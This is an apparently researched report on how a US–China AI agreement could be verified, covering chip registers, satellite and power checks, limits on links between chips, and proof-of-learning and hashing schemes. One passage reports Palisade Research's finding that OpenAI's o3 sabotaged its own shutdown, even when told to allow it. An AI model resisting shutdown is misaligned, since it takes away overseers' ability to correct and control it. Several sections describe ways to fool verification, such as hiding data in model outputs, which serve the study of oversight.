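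The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors. Chemicals have many civilian uses, but chemical weapons have only a small role in most armed forces, so its inspections threaten trade secrets more than military ones. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for rules that would protect their secrets. Negotiators never agreed on a similar inspection system for biological weapons. Daley attributes this partly to the technology and partly to ordinary disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls.

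Inspectors can also miss things. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. And states can end inspections they had agreed to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe had already collapsed.

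The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, has a dataset of 99 verified compliance mechanisms, or ways of checking that states meet particular obligations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in the data, signed between 1959 and 2015, while *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 31. In agreements between two parties, the parties' own inspectors did the checking in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, international bodies were responsible for nearly half of the mechanisms. They were also responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections.

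On this evidence, American and Chinese officials would probably inspect each other under a two-party AI agreement, and the joint secretariat that Daley proposes would be unusual. The case for a permanent inspectorate would be stronger if more countries joined. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend one that monitors compute continuously and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. They would make some challenge inspections automatic, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful friend. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing laboratories under two-party agreements and build an international inspectorate later.

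Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the data cannot support much more than these broad patterns. Many of the 61 mechanisms can come from one detailed American–Soviet treaty, so they are not independent examples. The dataset covers only agreements that states signed, so it omits talks that failed over inspection. A count of mechanisms also does not show whether they caught anyone cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add some obstacles specific to AI. For example, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while companies may pay senior AI engineers $500,000 to $3 million.

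### Would AI arms control be a disastrous mistake?

Dodge and Hochberg think a treaty would put the United States at a disadvantage, even with well-paid inspectors. In their view, the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and AI could help decide which prevails. They argue that the limits would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from anything that slowed the leader. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century of American idealism about arms control that ended in predictable disadvantage.

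They also consider verification close to impossible. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. They fear that international cooperation would spread the technology, as Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme sometimes helped countries that later built nuclear weapons. They would have the United States and its allies move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and cloud access. They cite estimates that control of these supplies could remain effective for five to ten years. (By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section with the verification and supply arguments, from a conversation with one of them.)

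Advocates of verified limits can answer much of this. A good inspection system is meant for states that do not trust each other, and Coe and Vaynman's model works even if one side is looking for a chance to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty, but acknowledge that other governments knew and chose not to act. An AI agreement could repeat that failure of enforcement, but it does not show that inspection failed. Coe and Vaynman found that both Britain and France thought the inspections in Germany had worked.

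Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on physical chips and on remote access to them. Such controls, like inspections, require someone to know where the chips are and who is using them. They admit that current controls leak, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Counting chips inside China with Chinese permission might well be easier than tracking them there without it.

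Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also weakens the case for speed. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in 7 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is extremely important. But if advanced models might escape their developers' control, an American victory in the race could still end badly for Americans.

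Their strongest argument is that a democracy may hesitate to abandon a treaty over ambiguous evidence of cheating, and a company that has obeyed a training limit for two years cannot recover the lost time. A duty to declare training runs carries less of this risk than a limit on training.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments talk without bargaining. Technical experts from both countries would meet regularly to share methods for testing models and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models.

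They think the current relationship can support no more than this. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants talks to produce some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. They also think the analyst Paul Triolo is too ambitious in wanting the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. They do not rule out red lines later, once smaller exchanges have built some trust.

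The proposal avoids the trade-off between transparency and security because neither country has to prove anything. It could make both countries' models safer if their engineers learn from each other. But it would not show Washington or Beijing whether the other was preparing a large training run, so it does little to reduce fear of a hidden breakthrough. It is a sensible use of the existing dialogue, though governments would still have to decide whether they wanted inspections.

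### Chinese objections

Chinese officials mainly describe the problem as unequal rights. Their Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold others back. On this view, an agreement that counted Chinese chips while Washington restricted China's supply of them would make an unfair arrangement permanent. Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization emphasised shared technology as well as rules. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as a way for Beijing to write the rules itself.

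China's foreign ministry makes a related argument about nuclear weapons, saying it is unreasonable to expect China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin has explained that China kept its numbers vague because uncertainty helped protect a small force from a first strike. Britain had a similar reason for hiding its empty stores in the 1930s. If Chinese leaders think about compute this way, inspections would worry them most while they are behind, because inspectors would reveal how far behind they are.

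These objections depend on the terms of inspection. A proposal would meet some of them if it covered American data centres as closely as Chinese ones and barred the use of inspection records to enforce export controls. Washington would find that bar hard to accept, and even if it agreed, Beijing would find it hard to trust that the records were not being used that way.

### What evidence could settle

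Dodge and Hochberg say that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Kimmel, the former diplomat, expects China to avoid negotiating limits while it is behind. An offer of equal inspections at a few named data centres would help show who is right. Kimmel's prediction would look more plausible if Beijing refused every version, and Dodge and Hochberg's warning would look more plausible if it agreed and then blocked the inspectors. Iraq shows, however, that obstruction can have other causes.

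Governments could also test whether inspectors can check a data centre without learning its secrets. Each could build a mock facility, let its own intelligence officers study the compliance records, and see what else they could work out. Daley considers it unproven that such records could withstand a hostile state. A trial could quickly expose a bad design, though it would not rule out cleverer analysis in future.

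The value of denying chips to China depends on how fast China closes the gap. If export controls can preserve a large lead for ten years, the United States gives up a lot by accepting limits. If the gap stays near the seven months that Finke estimates, or if China learns to make enough good chips, the controls are worth much less. Chip production and model performance will provide evidence on this every year, but there may be no evidence on whether a lead could become permanent until somebody has one.

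For now, there is a good case for accepting inspection only where inspectors would learn little beyond what they are there to check. Reciprocal checks on chip numbers and total computation at a few declared data centres seem worth trying, and neither country would lose its lead if the trial failed. Access to model weights or training methods would reveal far more, and a declaration agreement does not require it. Verifying a halt would require much more access, and people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether to allow it. Dodge and Hochberg fear China setting the terms more than they fear nobody controlling the most advanced AI, while Scher and colleagues fear the second more.

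## How could inspectors find and count AI chips?

Inspectors who counted the chips in a few declared data centres would not know whether the government had more elsewhere. To rule out a large secret training run, they would have to account for nearly every advanced AI chip in the country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They think a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, but that secret chip production would be much harder to set up.

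### From the factory to the data centre

Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a factory could compare its production records with camera footage, stock checks and interviews with staff. They would need the same access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

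Inspectors could also check a company's reported chip output against its purchases of parts. Suppose each chip carries six stacks of memory and a company reports making one million chips. If the memory makers sold it 6.6 million stacks, 600,000 are unexplained, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some may be spares or rejects, but the company would have to show them to inspectors.

A register would then list each finished chip's serial number, owner and location. Anyone who sold or moved a chip would have to update its entry, and shipping and storage companies would record each handover. The register could start with a few owners, since five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from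 manufacturers and distributors. They expect even secret government programmes to have bought their chips through channels that leave a trace.

Each data centre would declare its location and its chips. Inspectors could then keep accounts much as the IAEA does for nuclear material:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − destroyed = expected stock
40,000 + 12,000 − 1,500 − 500 = 50,000

Operators could easily cheat by reporting working chips as broken. An operator with 100,000 chips could write off 5 per cent of them each year and keep running them elsewhere, gaining 5,000 secret chips a year while its books still balanced. To prevent this, operators could keep failed chips under seal until inspectors had checked their identities and watched a machine shred them. American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty for the same reason.

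### Counting chips on site

Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, rather than checking all 50,000. If 1,000 chips, or 2 per cent, had been secretly removed, the probability that *n* checks would find nothing missing is about 0.98ⁿ. With 150 checks, inspectors would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the removal. If only 100 chips were missing, they would need about 1,500 checks for the same chance.

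This works only if the serial numbers are genuine. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that American prosecutors allege smugglers deceived inspectors with dummy servers and removed labels from real ones. Those inspections were often done by local salespeople, who had a reason not to look closely. Inspectors from a rival government would be more suspicious, but they could also be shown the wrong machine.

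A better check is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or what it has computed. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that nobody can copy from a label. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a state that tried to extract them in its own laboratories.

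Between visits, tamper-evident seals could show whether anyone had opened a server, and cameras could watch the racks. Inspectors could also monitor the exits, as they did at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. None of this requires new technology, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper describes inspections as possible almost immediately if governments allow access.

Random checks of the register would not reveal chips that the operator had never declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips hidden in secret rooms, or in parts of a declared data centre that supposedly contain none. Inspectors could search those areas, compare the building with its plans and use satellites to look for undeclared construction. They could also check the electricity supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a data centre draws roughly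 twice the rated power of its chips, so 50,000 H100s at 700 watts each should need about 70 megawatts. If the site drew 90 megawatts, the operator would need to explain the difference.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that size have such equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

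The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts is thin and comes mainly from one open-source program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also recommends infrared images, which could reveal the heat from a disguised building.

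Electricity records can narrow the search at about the same scale. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres probably use more than 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this range may leave out many in China. Small sites are harder to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s. Foreign inspectors would also need to get the records, either from the host country's electricity companies or through espionage.

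Supply-chain intelligence can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. Epoch AI has located the sites that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They think a hidden site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to build, but they cannot rule one out. An employee could expose a site of any size, but governments cannot rely on that.

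### How many chips exist, and how many have gone missing

Counts from public sources can be significantly wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an error about chips owned by the American company Oracle had inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents (a unit for comparing chips of different speeds), or 5 per cent. The total also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so each year of delay gives future inspectors many more chips to trace.

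ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the AI computing power available to China. Adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while estimating what Chinese AI services need gives 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is limited evidence that the figures are accurate.

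Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Indictments and news investigations support nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

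A higher estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. But SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count or explain its power figure. If the figure covers whole data centres and not only chips, there would be about half as many chips.

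Customs records can reveal smuggling that does not appear in company records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though the records do not prove it. Tracing individual sales finds far less. The American non-profit C4ADS found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

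Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. If the manufacturer cannot say where its chips went, a register that begins with its sales records will have gaps from the start.

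### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip that can prove its identity can also help to prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shenzhen could not pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. Its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds.

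Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It would probably catch an ordinary smuggler, but a state that extracted a chip's key could install the key in another device in Kuala Lumpur, which would then respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A chip that is never connected to the internet can't respond at all, so inspectors would know that something was wrong but not where to look.

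The US Chip Security Act would increase checks on exported chips, but accounts of its requirements differ. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the version a House committee passed 42–0 in March does not force companies to install tracking or remote shut-off. That version would accept some existing business practices as security measures and let the department waive some rules.

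The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports and chip-making equipment. By 11 November, the Trump administration had commented on the bills but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the final package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed the package, so it was unclear whether location checks would be compulsory.

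The American proposals cover chips that leave the United States and are meant to keep them out of China. An arms control agreement would also need to cover chips inside the United States, because China would want to check them. The same technology could serve both purposes, but China is unlikely to accept a system that the United States runs alone to enforce its export controls.

### Limiting the links between chips

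Once inspectors have found a group of chips, they need a way to let the chips do useful work but keep them out of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into pods of 128. Chips inside a pod could exchange data at the usual speed, around 400 gigabits a second, but each pod's link to the outside would carry only one megabit a second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

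This would hamper training much more than inference. In the usual way of training across pods, each pod works on different text and calculates a correction for every weight in the model. It sends these corrections out, receives the average from all the pods, and starts on the next batch. Scher and Thiergart use the example of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, which took about 6.2 seconds per batch. At two bytes per correction, each pod must send

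405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes a second

and receive as much. A pod that only runs the model for users needs about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Someone cheating would try to send less data between pods. In experiments, some researchers have made pods share corrections a hundred times less often, and others have compressed the corrections about a hundredfold. If both methods worked together, a pod would need to send 13 megabytes a second. The proposed link carries only 0.125 megabytes a second, so the training run would still take about a hundred times as long.

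The limit would also inconvenience honest operators, because loading the Llama model through such a link would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow full speed for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use these periods to share corrections between pods, but each pod would have processed about 28,000 batches alone since the last one, compared with up to 500 in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite. Pods that produce images or video might need faster links and closer supervision, and inspectors would have to check for hidden radio transmitters.

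Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers as an illustration. If cheats found a way to send ten times less data, the slowdown would be only tenfold. Because text compresses well, inspectors could then tighten the limit, but not indefinitely. The limit would also do little against training that consisted mostly of inference, such as having models write text for other models to learn from. Its main advantage is that inspectors can check cables and switches without seeing any code, data or model weights. Scher and Thiergart think the limit could be ready within two years.

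### How much undeclared hardware matters

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With limited links and a hundredfold slowdown, the same run would take about eight years. The operator could finish sooner, in just over six years, by training on a single pod of 128 chips without using the links. A single pod could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven and a half months, so a ceiling that low would require smaller pods.

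Undeclared chips have no such limits on their links. The ceilings in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the same calculation gives the time a hidden site would need to reach them:

| Hidden chips | Chance of detection by satellite | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost none | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
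| 1,000 | Low | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless well disguised | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | High, though not certain | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Someone secretly training a model for a year would need about 800 chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 0.004 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, far too few for inspectors to detect as missing from any register, and they would probably miss them in satellite images too. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take about 79,000 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Inspectors with a good register might detect that many missing chips, and would have a fair chance of finding them in satellite images if they were all in one place. Spreading the training over many sites would reduce that chance.

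Counting chips could therefore support a rule about training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP much better than one about runs of 10²⁵, and could hardly support one about runs of 10²⁴. But if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and about 80 hidden chips could then train it in a year.

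## How could a state prove what its chips computed without revealing secrets?

A count of chips shows how much computing a country can do, but not what it is computing. A country could use the same 50,000 chips for three months to answer customers' questions or to train a model larger than an agreement allows. Inspectors could find out by reading the operator's code, training data and model weights, but no government would let a rival do that. Researchers are working on ways to prove facts about a computation while keeping its contents secret. A perfect method would remove the trade-off between transparency and security that has caused many arms agreements to fail.

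### Sealing a record and checking parts of it

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Anyone who has the weights from just before a step, along with the same data and code, can repeat that step and should get the same result. An inspector can therefore check any short stretch of a training run without repeating the rest.

The operator must first make a record that it cannot change later. It can do this with a hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. During the work, the operator sends inspectors the hashes but keeps the files. If inspectors later need a file, they can have its hash recalculated and compare it with the one they already have.

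*SciCheck* (2026) applies this procedure to scientific research. The scientist divides a training run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, she saves the starting weights and settings, a list of the data batches, and the final weights. After each pass through the training data, she combines that pass's hashes into one and records it on a shared ledger. A random draw then picks some segments, and she can delete the rest. Another scientist re-runs the chosen segments and measures how far each result is from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

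The draw of segments for inspectors to check has to come after the sealing, because an operator that knew the selection in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the others. The operator also must not know when the checks will stop, or it could invent everything after that.

In an arms control agreement, the re-running would take place on equipment that both governments trusted, and inspectors would learn only whether each segment matched. Computer scientists published the basic idea in 2021 under the name Proof-of-Learning. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using it to check rules on large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Scher and Thiergart, who draw on Shavit, describe a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' work. Inspectors re-run part of that work, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden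 run. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted equipment "a tall order".

### How many segments to check

Random checks of segments work like random checks of chips' serial numbers. If 1 per cent of the recorded segments are false and a check always recognises a false one, the chance that 300 checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The length of the record hardly affects this result. If the record has 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the computation. For the trillion-weight model in the opening example, that is 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could perform in about ten days.

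But an operator that invented 1 per cent of that record and used the chips for something else would gain 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the entire ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Catching smaller frauds takes many more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a record that is 0.1 per cent false. With segments of the same length, the 1,000 chips would need about 110 days to run these checks.

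Shorter segments would reduce that work, since each check would repeat less of the run. With a million segments, the 3,200 checks would take 11 days. But the operator would have to save a million copies of the weights, at two terabytes each. It could delete most of them soon afterwards, as in *SciCheck*, though only if the draws took place during the run and not months later.

### Work that never enters the record

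Suppose an operator uses 40,000 chips for a declared run and 10,000 for a secret one, and keeps an honest record of the declared run only. Every segment in the record is true. The share of false segments is zero, and the chance of finding one is

1 − 1³⁰⁰ = 0

Checking every segment would not help either. Inspectors need a complete count of the chips, and then evidence that the record accounts for all the time those chips were available.

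Even a complete count leaves room for hidden computation, because chips never reach their top speed and inspectors cannot be sure how close they came. Suppose 40,000 chips each have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator claims that its training code achieves 35 per cent of this when it really achieves 40 per cent. The hidden difference is 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists estimating the best achievable efficiency as an open research problem. It also calls for tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

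### Tests of record-keeping software

Repeating a computation often gives slightly different results because chips round numbers, so small changes in the order of additions affect the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) handles this with two comparisons. The hashes must match exactly, which shows that nobody has altered the stored data. The recomputed numbers need only match within a tolerance, which depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. The re-run takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

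In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the field, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the training overhead of this system at 11 to 36 per cent. A model with 14 billion weights needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Those figures come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a relatively small set of data. A full training run uses far more examples, so its operator would have to store much less for each one.

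Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the storage by keeping a compact fingerprint of the weights. Their software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers after every training step and hashes the result. A dishonest change to a few weights would alter the fingerprint, and a change designed to leave it intact would have to affect many weights, which makes it easier to detect when the software replays a random sample of steps. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

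At that rate a 90-day run would take up to 107 days, a delay that a government might accept. The trust assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Liu and Sharma want to help researchers believe one another's published results. For speed, their software relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but an intelligence agency could assign a large team to reverse-engineering the program. Their largest model also had only a five-hundredth as many weights as the trillion-weight example.

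Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid both the disguised program and the re-run. An operator can use one to show mathematically that a result came from a stated computation, without revealing the model or the data. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. But proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a three-month training run, the same chips would need roughly 250 years to prove it.

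Proofs of inference are getting faster. The company Attestable claims to have proved the outputs of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens a second on one H100, about 20 times faster per token than a 2024 system with a smaller model. The company made the claim on its blog, without peer review. Faster proofs still would not show what a computation was for. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The proof is valid, although the large model did hardly any useful work.

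### The Oxford Martin scheme

In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues describe how two rival states could apply the procedure to whole data centres. They make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that an agreement might have to cover military and intelligence work. In their scheme, narrow-purpose devices in the operator's data centre make hashes, and a separate data centre under neutral control checks them.

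Both governments would first inspect the operator's hardware, and cameras and other sensors would then monitor it for changes. Hashing devices at the entrance to each pod of chips, or at the edge of the data centre, would hash all the traffic that passed through. The operator would keep a full copy of the traffic, and the other government would get only the hashes. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to put a device between every pair of chips, because chips in a pod exchange so much data.

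The devices have to be simple enough for both sides to trust. Hashing does not require the most advanced chips, so engineers from the two countries could make the devices together in an older factory. Alternatively, each government could install its own device on the same cable, and the two governments could compare the hashes. Only the operator's device would be allowed to store the traffic.

For a check, the operator would send encrypted files to the neutral data centre. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the earlier hashes and then re-run parts of the work. They could also run secret tests written by the other government. Each government would review the code before it ran, except for portions they had agreed to keep hidden. Both would learn the results, and the computers would then delete the files. Because the tests would use the actual data and code, they could check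 compliance with detailed rules, such as limits on what data developers may train on. Power readings could not reveal whether developers had followed such rules.

A third country or an international body would run the neutral data centre, and nothing would go in or out unless both governments agreed. Either government might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if someone tried to seize them. Harack and colleagues suggest building several centres in different countries, so that no host could gain leverage by threatening to shut one down.

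If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at selected material and report only a yes or no. The assessors would remember what they saw, so the operator might insist on restrictions afterwards. A moderate restriction would bar them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live and work for years in a place with no outside communications. Few qualified engineers seem likely to accept that.

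The scheme could also delay the use of a new model until it had passed the checks. Equipment in the operator's data centre would encrypt the finished weights with one key from each government, and the operator could not use the model until the other government released its key. This would give the operator a strong reason to answer questions quickly. But a rival government could hold up an expensive model by inventing a doubt, so the delay requires far more political trust than a check after the event.

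Re-running would not work as a check for some computations. A model that uses the internet while it works receives information that a later re-run may not reproduce, and it can also send information out. This is a growing problem because AI agents do much of their work online. Additional sensors could help show that the record is complete, but they could also expose secrets. Someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to recover data from it, even when the chip encrypts its work. Average readings over longer periods do not carry the same risk.

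Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install the hashing devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. They leave open how difficult and expensive this would be at scale. They are most doubtful about the neutral data centre, because they know of no public solution to its security problems. In 2025 they also knew of no civilian AI data centre that people believed could resist a serious attack by a state skilled in cyber operations. The neutral centre would hold secrets from both leading powers, so other countries would also have a strong motive to spy on it. Without a secure neutral centre, the hashes would still limit what the operator could later claim, but the governments would have nowhere safe to check those claims.

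### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues propose a more specific design for the device at the edge of a data centre. It hashes everything that enters or leaves, and no single processor in it needs to be trusted by both governments. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side first locks in a secret number. Both then reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result.

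An operator that ran a secret computation inside the building would want to get the results out. The gateway makes this harder by overwriting parts of each message that could hide a code, and by sending messages at fixed intervals so that their timing carries little information. The outputs of the AI models themselves are harder to clean. Because a re-run does not match perfectly, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

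200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that speed, someone could copy the two-terabyte model from the opening example out of the building in under five days. Exactly repeatable computation would close most of this gap. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that is supposed to make a model's outputs repeatable with little loss of speed, which suggests that commercial operators could adopt the practice.

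Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built hardware that filters traffic at the higher speed. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not prevent the work. It also depends on guards and sensors to stop signals from leaving by another route.

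### Security inside and beside the chip

Nvidia's H100 and newer chips already offer confidential computing, which includes a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs an attestation of the code it has run. Two governments could approve a program, run it on data that neither would show the other, and receive only the result. This requires no new AI chips. Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips can run confidential computing in large clusters at close to normal speed.

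But Harack and colleagues point out that the H100's confidential computing is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that extracted a chip's key could use it to sign false statements about any computation or the chip's location. Confidential computing is therefore safer in a neutral data centre, where both governments guard the machines, than in the operator's own building.

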